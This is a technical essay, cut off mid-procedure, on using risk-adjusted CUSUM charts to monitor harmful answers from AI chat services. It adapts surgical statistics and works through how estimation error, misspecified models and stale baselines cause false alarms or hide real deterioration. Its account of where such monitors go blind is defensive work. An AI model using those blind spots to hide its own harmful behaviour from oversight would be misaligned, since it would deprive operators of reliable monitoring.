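# Staleness and estimation error in the risk models behind risk-adjusted harm charts

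## How a risk-adjusted harm chart works

A risk-adjusted harm chart monitors an AI system by comparing the number of harms it causes with the number its operator should expect, given the requests it received. Suppose the operator of a chat service reviews its answers and marks some as harmful. The count of harmful answers may rise one week because the service got worse, or because more people asked about drug doses and fewer asked for help with spreadsheets. To tell these causes apart, the operator estimates each request's probability of harm from features known before the answer exists, such as topic and language, and then tracks whether there are more harmful answers than those probabilities predict.

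Harm rates do vary with features of this kind. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. About 5.3% of the answers helped with the harm when the requests went through the programming interface with no standing instructions from a product, compared with about 0.5% on the claude.ai website, where such instructions precede every conversation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which languages with few training resources were about three times as likely as well-resourced ones to draw harmful content from a model, even when the user meant no harm.

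Operators can also measure harm on real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers 20 kinds of undesired behaviour across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. These measurements give rates for a whole service, but a risk-adjusted chart needs a probability of harm for each request.

The method comes from heart surgery. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) adapted the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to patients who differ widely in their risk of dying. The original chart was an industrial tool from the 1950s for detecting small, lasting changes in a production process. Most of the measured evidence on such charts still comes from surgery and industrial quality control, so applying it to a chat service means extrapolating from those fields.

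Steiner and colleagues used records of 6,994 operations performed at one UK heart surgery centre between 1992 and 1998. Of these patients, 461 (6.6%) died within 30 days. The first two years, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, were the baseline period (Phase I), which provides the data for fitting the risk model and setting the alarm threshold. The other five years were the monitoring period (Phase II), in which new cases are added to the chart one at a time. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, observes that later researchers have mainly used this same set of patients. Their results are therefore easy to compare, but much of the literature rests on data from one hospital in the 1990s.

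### From expected risk to a running sum

The risk model is usually a logistic regression, a formula for the logarithm of the odds of harm. If p is the probability of harm, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the surgical model is

log[p/(1 − p)] = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score

The Parsonnet score summarizes a patient's condition before heart surgery, including factors such as age, diabetes and kidney function, as a whole number. In these data it ranged from 0 to 71. A chat service's model would replace this single score with a term for each topic, language and other feature. The 2000 paper prints the slope as 0.77, which cannot be right because it would give a patient with a score of 10 a 98% chance of dying. Wittenberg's fit to the same data gives 0.0768, and a slope of 0.077 reproduces the 2000 paper's figure of an 86% chance of dying for the highest-risk patients.

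Some features should be left out of the risk model even though they predict harm. In Anthropic's tests through the programming interface, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses somewhat less often than the earlier Claude Opus 5 (94.7% against 96.3%). If an operator entered the model version as a risk feature, the expected harm would rise along with the actual harm, and the chart would not show the drop in safety it is meant to detect. In surgery, the Parsonnet score similarly leaves out the technical difficulty of the patient's coronary arteries. Steiner and colleagues think this is wise, because a surgeon who judged the difficulty could inflate it, knowingly or not, and always appear to do better than predicted.

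With the expected probabilities in hand, the designer chooses an odds ratio R, the size of deterioration that the chart should catch fastest. Steiner and colleagues chose R = 2, a doubling of the odds of death. If the odds go up by a factor R, a case with expected probability p has the new probability Rp/(1 − p + Rp). The case's score, W, is the natural logarithm of a ratio: how probable its outcome is under the raised odds, divided by how probable it is under the baseline. That works out as

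- W = log[R/(1 − p + Rp)] if harm occurs
- W = log[1/(1 − p + Rp)] if it does not

For R = 2 the cardiac model gives these scores:

| Parsonnet score | Expected risk of death | W if the patient dies | W if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | +0.67 | −0.024 |
| 10 | 5.2% | +0.64 | −0.050 |
| 20 | 10.5% | +0.59 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 54% | +0.26 | −0.43 |

A death always scores log 2, about 0.69, more than survival would have scored for the same patient. The patient's expected risk determines how much of that difference is a penalty to the surgeon for a death and how much is a credit for survival. For a low-risk patient, the penalty is nearly the full 0.69 and the credit is almost zero. At a risk score of 50, death is the more likely outcome, so the penalty is small and the credit is large.

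The chart itself is a running sum of these scores that never drops below zero:

X = max(0, previous X + W), starting from X = 0

The floor keeps the sum near zero while all is well. Without it, a surgeon's long good record would push the sum far down, and a later run of deaths would have to bring it back up before anyone noticed a problem. After one death at Parsonnet score 0, about 28 similar patients have to survive before the sum is back where it was. The model predicts one death in about 41 such patients, so the sum drifts down on average. If the odds of death double, about one patient in 21 dies and the sum drifts up.

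Harmful answers from a chat service are probably much rarer than deaths after heart surgery. For a request with an expected probability of harm of 1 in 10,000, a harmful answer scores +0.69 and a harmless one about −0.0001, so it takes nearly 7,000 harmless answers to such requests to offset one harmful answer. The arithmetic is the same as in surgery, but the amount of traffic is different, and so is the difficulty of knowing whether the true probability is 1 in 10,000 or 2 in 10,000.

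Steiner and colleagues charted individual surgeons' results with and without risk adjustment. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, and a CUSUM without risk adjustment signalled in early 1995 that the trainees were doing better than their peers. But trainees got the straightforward cases, and the signal disappeared after adjustment for this. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a raised death rate before the end of 1994, and this signal also disappeared after adjustment. In both cases, investigators would have looked for a cause that did not exist. A chat product that attracts an unusual share of medical or legal questions could be misjudged in the same way as the experienced surgeon.

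A simpler chart adds up observed deaths minus expected deaths (1 − p for each death, −p for each survivor). It is easier to read but slower to signal. Steiner and colleagues calculated that, with false alarms equally rare on both charts, theirs would take 215 patients on average to signal a doubling of the odds of death, against 485 for the simpler chart. This large advantage was calculated for this dataset and isn't guaranteed in general. Papers often call the log-likelihood scores optimal, but Woodall, Fogel and Steiner (2015) point out in *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality* that the proof assumes identically distributed observations, an assumption that fails when patients have different risks.

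### The control limit and the average run length

The chart signals when X reaches the control limit, h, which Steiner and colleagues set at 4.5. Starting from zero, X would reach that limit after seven consecutive deaths at Parsonnet score 0, or 18 at score 50. Lowering the limit causes more false alarms, while raising it delays the detection of real harm. *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes* (Steiner, Cook and Farewell, 2001) shows both effects on one graph for a set of heart operations on newborns, giving the expected number of innocent doctors investigated and the expected number of excess deaths before the chart signals a doubling of the odds. An AI operator would weigh unnecessary investigations against additional harmful answers.

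Statisticians choose the limit using the average run length (ARL), the mean number of cases until a signal. The usual error rates of a statistical test don't help here, because such a test ends after a fixed sample, whereas a CUSUM runs until it signals and will eventually do so by chance even if nothing has changed. The process is "in control" while harms occur at the normal rate for the cases that arrive. The in-control ARL should be long, because every signal in that state is a false alarm, and the ARL after a real deterioration should be short. For the cardiac chart, the 2000 paper gives an in-control ARL of about 9,600 patients, or roughly nine years of operations, and an ARL of 215 patients when the odds double.

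No simple formula gives the ARL, so Steiner and colleagues approximated it with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. They divided the range from 0 to the limit h into small steps by multiplying all the values by 60 and rounding. The limit of 4.5 becomes 270 steps, a death at Parsonnet score 0 moves the sum up 40 steps, and a survival at that score moves it down one. They then calculated how often each move happens. For example, 22% of the trainees' patients had a score of 0, and 2.5% of those were expected to die, so 0.55% of all the trainees' patients produce the 40-step rise and 21.45% produce the one-step fall. Doing this for every Parsonnet score gives a table T of the probabilities of moving from any position below the limit to any other.

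The expected number of cases to a signal from a given position equals one, for the next case, plus the expected number from the position the sum moves to after that case. If a is the column of these expected numbers, one for each position, then a = 1 + Ta, where 1 is a column of ones. The solution is a = (I − T)⁻¹1, where I is the identity matrix. The entry for position zero is the ARL of a newly started chart. To get the ARL after the odds of death double, one keeps the same scores and recalculates the probabilities in T with the higher death rates.

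The published in-control ARL of 9,600 was too high because about 250 positions are too few for scores as small as −0.024. Multiplied by 60, that score is −1.46, and rounding it to −1 removes nearly a third of it for every surviving patient in the lowest-risk group. Wittenberg repeated the calculation with a better rounding scheme and up to 80,000 positions, and got 7,387.7. A hundred million simulated runs gave 7,388.0. False alarms on the original chart would therefore come about 30% more often than its designers believed, even if the risk model is right.

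Steiner and colleagues also ran a mirror-image chart, with R = ½ and a limit of −4, to catch improvements. Its corrected in-control ARL is 6,112. A signal on this chart also matters for detecting harm, because it suggests that the expected risks are too high and that the main chart has lost sensitivity. They advise re-estimating the failure rate when this happens. Running both charts makes false signals more frequent. Woodall and colleagues quote an approximation in which the reciprocal of the combined ARL is the sum of the reciprocals of the separate ARLs. Here it gives a false signal on one chart or the other about every 3,300 patients.

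In-control run lengths also vary widely around their average. They follow a roughly geometric distribution, so a chart with an ARL of 7,400 has roughly a one-in-eight chance of a false alarm within its first 1,000 cases. Woodall and colleagues mention proposals to set limits by the probability of a false alarm within a given number of cases instead. They also prefer ARLs that allow for a change some time after monitoring starts, which is more realistic than assuming the problem was present from the first case.

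### What a signal depends on

Woodall and colleagues describe risk-adjusted methods as detecting deviations from the risk model's predictions. Deterioration of the system is only one possible cause of such deviations. To read a signal as deterioration, the operator has to assume that the expected risks would still be right if the system had not changed. In surgery, the model is often built from the combined data of many hospitals. The chart then compares a hospital with an outside standard, and may signal even when that hospital's performance has not changed for years.

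The control limit also has to suit the case mix (the distribution of expected risk among the cases), because the Markov chain uses that distribution. Wittenberg found, for instance, that a limit giving an in-control ARL of 7,500 for the whole baseline period gave about 10,800 for one surgeon whose patients were mostly low-risk, even with every expected risk correct.

The standard for counting harms can also change, because people or programs must judge whether an answer is harmful, whereas death within 30 days leaves little room for interpretation. In its 2026 tests of influence operations, Anthropic adopted criteria that count partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model doesn't complete the request. If an operator made such a change in the middle of the monitoring period, the chart would climb with no change in the AI system. Changing the grader could have a similar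 effect. In a related study of public conversations, OpenAI had a language model judge the answers in 19 categories, and a new judge model may well judge some answers differently.

Nearly all of this work also assumes that outcomes are independent, given the risks. That seems reasonable for patients on different days, but much less so for a chat service, where one user may send hundreds of variants of a request, or a trick for getting round the safeguards may spread online in an afternoon. Harms would then arrive in clusters and push the sum over the limit more often than the calculated ARL implies. Such a cluster may be worth investigating, but it is not evidence that the model itself has changed.

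### Estimation error, misspecification and staleness

Expected risks can be wrong for different reasons, and the remedies differ.

Estimation error comes from fitting the risk model and the control limit to a finite sample. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, illustrate it with an imaginary population in which low-, medium- and high-risk patients die at rates of 3%, 9% and 21%. A random sample of 1,000 patients shows rates of 4%, 10% and 25%. The designer calculates from this sample that a limit of 3.2 will give an in-control ARL of 1,000, but the correct limit for the population is 3.0. The chart's true in-control ARL is 1,200, and it will detect a real deterioration more slowly than intended. Another sample could have given a limit that was too low. The in-control ARL of a chart with an estimated baseline is therefore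 random, as *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) notes, and it can vary widely. In Jones and Steiner's simulations with about 50 deaths in the baseline period and a target of 1,000, the true values ranged from 564 to 1,420.

Those simulations assume that the formula has the right form and includes the right features. If it doesn't, the model is misspecified, and more data won't remove the resulting error. In the cardiac model, the log odds of death rise linearly with the Parsonnet score. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* (Knoth, Wittenberg and Gan, 2019) raises the score to a power so that the relationship can curve, and calculates how a chart performs if its designer chose the wrong power. The wrong choice hardly mattered for some patient mixes but doubled the false-alarm rate for others. A model can also be misspecified because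 it omits interactions between features, which Woodall and colleagues note are almost never included in surgical risk models. A model for chat requests without interactions would have one term for drug questions and another for Hindi, and would underestimate the risk of drug questions in Hindi if the combination is worse than the two terms together imply.

Staleness, by contrast, can affect a model that was accurate when it was new. Woodall and colleagues warn that as surgical care improves, an old risk model begins to overestimate the probability of death. A hospital's performance can then worsen considerably and still look normal when judged against that model. Conditions may change faster for AI systems. OpenAI lists a major product change, a new tool, a world event and the season among the reasons past conversations may not match future use. Some of these change only the case mix, which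 a sound risk model can adjust for. Others change the risk of a request even though its recorded features stay the same. For example, a question about medication may carry a different risk once the AI system can search the web before it answers.

A designer can reduce estimation error by using a longer baseline period. But the extra data come from further back, when the system and its users may have been different, so a longer baseline can also be more stale.

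## What a wrong baseline does to the chart

The effect of a wrong baseline on the chart depends mostly on k, the true harm rate divided by the rate the risk model predicts, whether the baseline is wrong through estimation error, misspecification or staleness. The baseline is right when k = 1. When k = 1.1, harms occur 10% more often than predicted, even though the system is behaving normally.

When harms are rare, the scores become simple. A harmful answer adds almost exactly ln R to the running sum (ln is the natural logarithm), and a harmless one subtracts about (R − 1)p, where p is the modelled probability of harm. Harm really occurs with probability kp, so the mean movement of the sum per case is

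μ = kp ln R − (R − 1)p = p(k ln R − (R − 1))

For a chart with R = 2, the mean movement per case is p(0.693k − 1). With a correct baseline, the sum falls by an average of 0.307p per case, and after a real doubling of harm it rises by 0.386p. The mean movement is zero at k = 1/0.693 = 1.44.

### A baseline that is too low

On a chart with R = 2, if the true rate is more than 44% above the modelled one, the sum climbs on average and eventually triggers a false alarm, even though the system has not changed. In general, the sum climbs on average when the ratio of the true rate to the modelled rate exceeds k = (R − 1)/ln R. This threshold is 1.23 for R = 1.5 and 1.82 for R = 3, so a chart tuned to detect smaller deteriorations also tolerates less error in its baseline.

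Below the tipping point the sum drifts down, and only a chance run of harms can carry it to the control limit. A standard approximation from sequential analysis gives the average run length in that case:

ARL ≈ (exp(θb) − 1 − θb)/(θ|μ|)

Here b is the control limit plus an allowance for overshoot, because the last harm usually carries the sum past the limit. For rare harms the allowance is a third of the jump that one harm causes, or about 0.23 when R = 2. θ is the non-zero solution of k(R^θ − 1) = θ(R − 1). The probability that the sum climbs a height x by chance shrinks roughly as exp(−θx), so a smaller θ makes such climbs more likely. A correct baseline gives θ = 1, but θ falls to 0.75 at k = 1.1 and to 0.52 at k = 1.2. Since the formula multiplies θ by the limit and puts the product in an exponent, a small error in the baseline has a large effect on false alarms.

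The table applies the formula to a chat service with a modelled risk of 1 in 10,000 per request, R = 2 and a limit of 4.5. When the sum drifts upwards, θ is negative and the denominator uses the absolute value of θ.

| k | Mean requests to a false alarm | Mean requests to a signal after harm doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 billion | 3.5 million |
| 0.72 | 58 million | 320,000 |
| 0.8 | 23 million | 200,000 |
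| 0.9 | 8.3 million | 130,000 |
| 1.0 | 3.5 million | 97,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.7 million | 76,000 |
| 1.2 | 930,000 | 62,000 |
| 1.44 | 320,000 | 43,000 |

A baseline 10% too low therefore roughly halves the in-control ARL. At k = 1.2 the ARL is about a quarter of what it should be, and at k = 0.9 it is about 2.4 times as long as it should be. These figures are approximations, and no published study has measured them. For the cardiac chart, the formula gives an in-control ARL of about 5,400 patients, well short of the accurate 7,388 that Wittenberg calculated, because many heart patients had risks too high for the formula's assumption that deaths are rare. The ratios are more reliable. In a rough calculation with the full range of cardiac risks, the ARL still falls by about half when the true odds of death are 10% above the modelled odds.

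*Risk-Adjusted Control Charts for Health Care Monitoring* (Albers, 2011) cites 1997 work by Chen, Connelly and Mantel in which a 10% bias in the estimated harm rate raised the false-alarm rate by 30 to 90%. The approximation gives a rise of a little over 100%. I expect the figures to agree only in order of magnitude, because Chen and colleagues studied the "sets" and "cuscore" techniques, two other ways of monitoring rare events.

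The size of the rise also depends on the limit. With k = 1.1, the formula gives 56% more false alarms at a limit of 3, about 107% more at 4.5 and 187% more at 6. The higher the limit, the more the false-alarm rate depends on getting the baseline right. This matters particularly for AI systems, because a service with millions of requests a day needs a high limit to avoid constant false alarms.

An operator can't easily tell from the alarms alone that the baseline is too low. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, simulated the cardiac chart with a correct risk model, and more than half of the false alarms came before the designed ARL. In simulations where the odds of death doubled only after thousands of patients (9,000 in the latest case), up to 70% of the charts signalled before the odds changed. One early alarm is therefore normal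 even with a sound baseline, and it takes several to show that the ARL is half what the designer intended.

### A baseline that is too high

If k is below 1, false alarms become rarer, but the chart takes longer to detect a real increase in harm (last column of the table). At k = 0.8, a doubling of harm takes twice as long to detect as it should, and the delay grows quickly as k falls further.

The critical value is k = 0.72. A doubling of harm turns k into 2k. If k was below 0.72, 2k is still below 1.44, so the mean movement of the sum stays at or below zero even after the deterioration. The chart may still signal, but only through a chance run of harms. Suppose the true risk has fallen to half the modelled risk. A later doubling brings it back to the modelled rate, and the chart then signals once every 3.5 million requests on average. This is its false-alarm rate under a correct baseline,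 so the chart provides no evidence of the deterioration.

A real improvement can leave the baseline too high and delay the detection of later harm. If a new safety filter cuts harmful answers by 40%, from 1 in 10,000 to 0.6 in 10,000, and a later update doubles the rate to 1.2 in 10,000, harm is only 20% above the old baseline, and the chart needs about 930,000 requests to signal. With a baseline of 0.6 in 10,000, it would need about 160,000. By the time of the signal, the update has caused about 56 additional harmful answers with the old baseline, compared with about 10 with the new one. The delay is reasonable for an operator who only wants to enforce a fixed standard, because the service is still almost as safe as when monitoring began. But an operator who wants to know whether the latest update did damage will find out very late.

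The operator is also more likely to discover a baseline that is too low than one that is too high. A low baseline produces alarms, and somebody who investigates enough of them will probably start to doubt the risk model. When the baseline is too high, the chart stays quiet, as it would for a safe system, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

A second chart for improvements, like the one Steiner and colleagues ran, can supply that reason. With R = ½, the formula for the mean movement becomes p(0.5 − 0.693k), which is positive when k is below 0.72. The second chart therefore starts to move steadily towards its own limit at the same value of k where the main chart stops responding reliably to a doubling. The two thresholds match for any pair of charts with odds ratios R and 1/R.

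In the safety filter example, a second chart with the cardiac limit of 4 would signal, on average, about 300,000 requests after the filter is introduced. The operator could then re-estimate the harm rate before the bad update arrives. The second chart protects less against moderate errors. At k = 0.8 it takes about 800,000 requests to signal, and until then the main chart is half as fast as its designer intended.

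Another approach does without a known baseline. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, cite Braun's finding that a wrong pre-change rate can significantly affect the performance of methods that rely on it. Their alternative splits the record at every possible point and uses Fisher's exact test to check whether harms were more frequent after the split than before. The test's probabilities do not depend on the unknown harm rate, but the control limits do somewhat, so Ross and colleagues set them for the worst case, a rate of 50%. In their simulations, a chart with an intended ARL of 500 had an actual ARL of about 1,000 when the rate was 1%, and harmful answers are probably far rarer than that. The method also has no risk adjustment, so an influx of medical questions would look the same as a deterioration.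 I don't think it can replace a risk model for a chat service, though it might be useful within a narrow group of similar requests.

### When the errors differ between kinds of request

So far k has been the same for every case. In practice a model may overestimate the risk of some requests and underestimate that of others. Suppose segment j makes up a share w of the traffic, with modelled risk p and its own ratio k. For rare harms, the chart behaves as if every case had the single ratio

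k = Σ wⱼpⱼkⱼ / Σ wⱼpⱼ

This is an average of the segments' ratios, weighted by the harms the model expects from each. Albers derives the same formula for a related chart, which signals when a set number of harms arrives too quickly. Albers's ratios represent real changes in risk, but the algebra is the same for errors in the model. In one of Albers's examples, the risk falls by two-ninths for mild cases and triples for severe ones. Total harm doubles, and the ARL drops from 200 harms to about 36, just as it would if every patient's risk had doubled.

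Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 90% of a chat service's requests are everyday ones, with a modelled risk of 1 in 10,000, and 10% are medical, with a modelled risk of 9 in 10,000. The true risks are 0.5 and 13.5 in 10,000. For every 100,000 requests, the model expects 9 harms from each segment, or 18 in all. The true risks give an average of 4.5 and 13.5, which also total 18. Overall calibration is perfect and false alarms are as rare as they should be, even though the true risk is 50% below the modelled risk for every everyday request and 50% above it for every medical one.

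The trouble begins when the traffic changes:

| Medical share of requests | Expected harms per 100,000 | Actual harms per 100,000 | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 18 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 34 | 44 | 1.29 |
| 2% | 11.6 | 7.6 | 0.66 |

If medical questions rise to 30% of the traffic, the chart gives a false alarm about every 170,000 requests, compared with about every 800,000 if the model had both risks right. If medical questions fall to 2%, k drops below 0.72, and the chart takes about 460,000 requests to signal a doubling of harm, compared with 130,000 with the right risks. The same model can thus cause false alarms in one month and hide real harm in another, because the risk adjustment fails at its purpose of allowing for changes in traffic.

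Separate charts for the two segments would be wrong from the start. The medical chart has k = 1.5 and would give a false alarm after about 30,000 medical requests. The everyday chart has k = 0.5, so a doubling of harm there would look normal. Checking overall calibration would miss both problems, but comparing expected and actual harms within each segment would reveal them, given enough harms to count.

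Several modelling mistakes lead to this pattern. A slope that is too steep overestimates risk for the most dangerous requests and underestimates it for the safest, so the chart becomes less sensitive when traffic gets riskier. A slope that is too flat does the opposite and causes false alarms.

A missing feature is harder to find because the data has no column that the operator can use to compare the two groups. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 with harmful requests, for instance, the rate of harmful answers was 5.3% through the programming interface and 0.5% on the website. If an operator fitted a risk model for such requests without including the route, at a time when 10% came through the interface, the predicted rate of harm would be 0.98%. If the interface's share then rose to 20%, the true rate would be 1.46%, which makes k = 1.49. The chart would climb steadily to a false alarm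 even though the AI system and every recorded feature of the traffic had stayed the same.

The link function, which turns a sum of feature effects into a probability, can also be wrong. In a logistic model, each feature multiplies the odds of harm. Suppose the ordinary risk is 1 in 10,000 and either of two features alone raises it to 10 in 10,000. The logistic model predicts about 100 in 10,000 when both are present. If the extra risks add instead of multiplying, the true figure is 19 in 10,000 and k is about 0.2 for those requests. Such combinations may be so rare in the baseline period that the data provide little evidence of whether the risks multiply or add.

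The wrong curve that Knoth and colleagues studied is another mistake of this kind. Their power transformation of the Parsonnet score s, as Wittenberg's software for the method defines it, is

((1 + s)^δ − 1)/δ

With δ = 1, this is the original score, and each extra point has the same effect on the log odds. As δ approaches 0, it becomes ln(1 + s). Going from a score of 0 to 10 then adds 2.4, while going from 60 to 70 adds only 0.15, so the log odds rise quickly among the healthier patients and level off among the sickest. Knoth and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate δ from data.

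A wrong δ doubled the false-alarm rate only for some patient mixes, which is about what a uniform baseline error of 10% would do. Wittenberg reports that Knoth and colleagues created two new mixes from the cardiac data, one by removing the patients without other health conditions and the other by removing everyone below the median risk score. A fitted curve of the wrong shape is too high for some scores and too low for others. These errors offset each other less when half the patients are removed, which probably explains much of the difference between mixes.

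An operator who suspects a particular error can calculate its effect before relying on the chart. RDocumentation's *racusum_arl* page describes a function from the same group's software that accepts two probabilities for each risk score: the modelled risk, which determines the chart's scores, and a second that can be the observed death rate, which determines how often harms occur. Any difference between the two affects the calculated ARL. For a model with many features, simulation may be easier. The procedure in *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) simulates a baseline sample from an assumed true model and fits a model that may have the wrong form. It then sets the control limit as though the fitted model were correct and runs the chart many times on new data from the true model. Repeating this with fresh baseline samples gives a distribution of false-alarm probabilities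 that includes error from both the limited sample and the wrong form.

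## Estimation error from a limited baseline sample

A baseline can be wrong from the first day of monitoring because its sample contained too few harms. Suppose an operator labels n requests and finds D harmful answers, which gives an estimated harm rate of D/n. If harms are rare and independent, D varies between samples with a standard deviation of about √D. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is therefore

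√D/D = 1/√D

The relative standard error depends only on the number of harms, so 100 harms give one of 10% whether they came from 2,000 requests or 2 million.

To estimate the rate to within 10% with 95% confidence, the operator needs a baseline sample with about 384 harms, found by solving 1.96/√D = 0.1, where D is the number of harms. At one harm in 10,000 requests, that means labelling about 3.8 million requests. At the same rate, OpenAI's 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations would contain only about 130 harms, giving a relative standard error of 9%. Halving the error takes four times as many harms.

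Even with this much labelling, the false-alarm rate remains uncertain, because a 10% error in the estimate can halve the chat-service chart's in-control ARL or multiply it by 2.4.

Estimation error is larger when harms are clustered. If harmful answers come in groups of five because users repeat a successful trick, 100 harms carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, so the relative standard error is 22%.

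A risk model also has to estimate the effect of each feature from the same limited set of harms. If one language accounts for 10 harms out of 100, the logarithm of its estimated risk relative to the other languages has a standard error of about √(1/10 + 1/90) = 0.33. The true relative risk could plausibly be almost twice the estimate or about half of it.

For a group with no recorded harms, an ordinary fit puts the risk at or near zero. Harmless answers in that group then subtract little or nothing from the running sum, so the sum stays high after a harmful one. But a group with no harms in 10,000 requests could have a true rate as high as 3 in 10,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper-sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, recommend a Bayes estimator for baselines without any events, which keeps the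 rate above zero by combining the data with a prior estimate.

### How much the run length varies between baselines

Jones and Steiner measured the effect on a surgical chart by simulation. They treated the 6,994 heart patients, and a logistic model fitted to them, as the true population, and then repeated four steps:

1. Draw a baseline sample from the population.
2. Use the sample to estimate the case mix and the risk model.
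3. Find the control limit that would give the target in-control ARL if those estimates were correct.
4. Calculate the ARL that this limit gives under the true case mix and risk model, both in control and after the odds of death double.

They drew 1,000 samples for each setting. With a target ARL of 1,000 patients, the correct limit was 2.71, and the results varied as follows:

| Patients in sample | Expected deaths | SD of control limit | SD of true in-control ARL | SD of ARL after odds double |
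|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 50 | 0.11 | 131.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,520 | 100 | 0.074 | 89.2 | 3.8 |
| 2,280 | 150 | 0.061 | 73.6 | 3.1 |
| 3,040 | 200 | 0.053 | 64.4 | 2.7 |
| 3,800 | 250 | 0.047 | 56.8 | 2.4 |

The true in-control ARLs averaged close to 1,000 in every row. With 50 deaths, the time to detect a doubling of the odds ranged from 86 to 125 patients, with an expected value of 110. This spread was much narrower than that of the in-control ARL, which ranged from 564 to 1,420. Jones and Steiner estimated that detecting the change after 125 patients instead of 86 would mean about three additional deaths.

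A separate set of simulations kept the sample at 1,520 patients and varied the death rate. At a rate of 3.5%, which gave about 54 deaths, the standard deviation of the ARL was 125.9. This is nearly the same as for 760 patients with 50 deaths, so doubling the number of patients made almost no difference when the number of deaths stayed about the same. At a rate of 12.2%, which gave 185 deaths, the standard deviation was 60.5.

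The spread also grew in proportion to the target. For samples with 100 deaths, it was 43.2 for a target of 500 and 129.9 for a target of 1,500, about 9% of the target in both cases.

Most of the error came from estimating the overall death rate. When Jones and Steiner gave every patient the same 6.6% risk, which left no case mix or Parsonnet effect to estimate, the standard deviation fell only from 89.2 to 79.7. This comparison suggests that uncertainty about the overall rate accounts for about 80% of the variance. A likely reason is that a logistic regression with an intercept makes total expected deaths equal total actual deaths in the data used to fit it, so its errors for different patients largely cancel as long as the case mix stays the same.

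An operator with 100 labelled harms could therefore have a reasonable chart for the whole service but a very poor one for a single language.

### An error that the simulations seem to leave out

The figures probably understate the effect of estimation error. In the last step of the simulation, Jones and Steiner combine the estimated limit with the true risk model. A real operator doesn't have the true model and must also use the estimated one to score each case. If the simulation scored cases with the true model, its results include the error in the control limit but not the error in the running sum.

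The published numbers fit this reading. For target ARLs of 500, 1,000 and 1,500, the average limits were 2.16, 2.72 and 3.07, and the average true ARLs were 504, 1,011 and 1,526. Interpolating between these pairs on a logarithmic scale gives an ARL of 564 for a limit of 2.25 and 1,422 for a limit of 3.01. In the simulations with 50 deaths, the limits ranged from 2.25 to 3.01 and the ARLs from 564 to 1,420. The limit alone therefore seems to determine the ARL. If the scores had also varied between samples, charts with the same limit would have had different ARLs, and such a close match would be unlikely. This is an inference, as Jones and Steiner don't discuss the point.

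The omission could matter a great deal. Suppose a chart has R = 2 and a target ARL of 1,000 cases, and the true harm rate is 10% above the estimate. By the approximation for rare harms, the error in the limit alone lowers the true ARL to about 910. If the scores also come from the estimated rate, the ARL falls to about 680. If the true rate is 10% below the estimate, the two ARLs are about 1,110 and 1,620. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is about four times as large as the error from the limit alone. With 100 harms in the baseline, the standard deviation of the true ARL might then be closer to 40% of the target than to the 9% in the simulations.

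### The average chart and the chart in use

An operator normally fits the risk model to one baseline sample and keeps using it for some time. The ARL of the resulting chart is called the conditional ARL because it depends on the sample the operator drew. Averaging it over all the samples the operator might have drawn gives the unconditional ARL.

The unconditional ARL can look satisfactory while many individual charts perform badly. Suppose two operators each aim for one false alarm every 3.5 million requests. The first operator's true rate is 10% above its estimate, so it gets a false alarm every 1.7 million requests. The second's is 10% below its estimate, so it gets one every 8.3 million. The average is 5 million, which is above the target, even though the first operator gets about twice as many false alarms as intended. Lowering the limit to bring the average down to 3.5 million would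 give the first operator even more.

Gandy and Kvaløy's *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* shows this for a CUSUM of normally distributed measurements. Correcting the average produced more short ARLs, because a few very long run lengths dominate the average. The conditional ARL matters even more when several charts share a baseline. If an AI company applies one risk model to ten products and the model underestimates harm, all ten charts give too many false alarms, and their agreement is not independent evidence of a deterioration.

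The choice of measure also changes how much data seems sufficient. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) recounts that Charles Quesenberry recommended about 300 observations for a Shewhart chart, which compares each measurement with fixed limits. With that many, the chart behaves on average as if its designer knew the true parameters. Later researchers looked at the variation between users and often arrived at several thousand observations for charts that monitor a standard deviation. Saleh and colleagues (2016) concluded in *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* that CUSUM charts would need "impractically large" baseline samples to reduce this variation sufficiently.

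Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, reports that 100 or more groups of baseline measurements keep the bias in an industrial chart's run length near 1%. This result is useful for judging average performance, but individual charts can differ widely even when the bias is small. The chart also monitors a ratio of two continuous measurements, each of which carries far more information than a yes-or-no outcome that is almost always "no".

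Since large enough samples are often out of reach, Does and colleagues recommend a criterion that Willem Albers and Wilbert Kallenberg introduced. The designer chooses a limit for which

P(conditional ARL > target ARL) = 1 − α

where α is small, such as 0.05 or 0.1. With α = 0.1, about nine in ten operators who follow the procedure get a chart with at least the target ARL.

### Setting the limit with the bootstrap

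The true harm rate is unknown, so the designer can't calculate directly how far the baseline might be off. Gandy and Kvaløy estimate this with the bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the existing one to see how much an estimate varies. For a risk-adjusted chart with a 90% guarantee, the procedure is:

1. Fit the risk model to the n baseline cases. Find the limit c that would give the target ARL if future cases were distributed exactly like the baseline sample.
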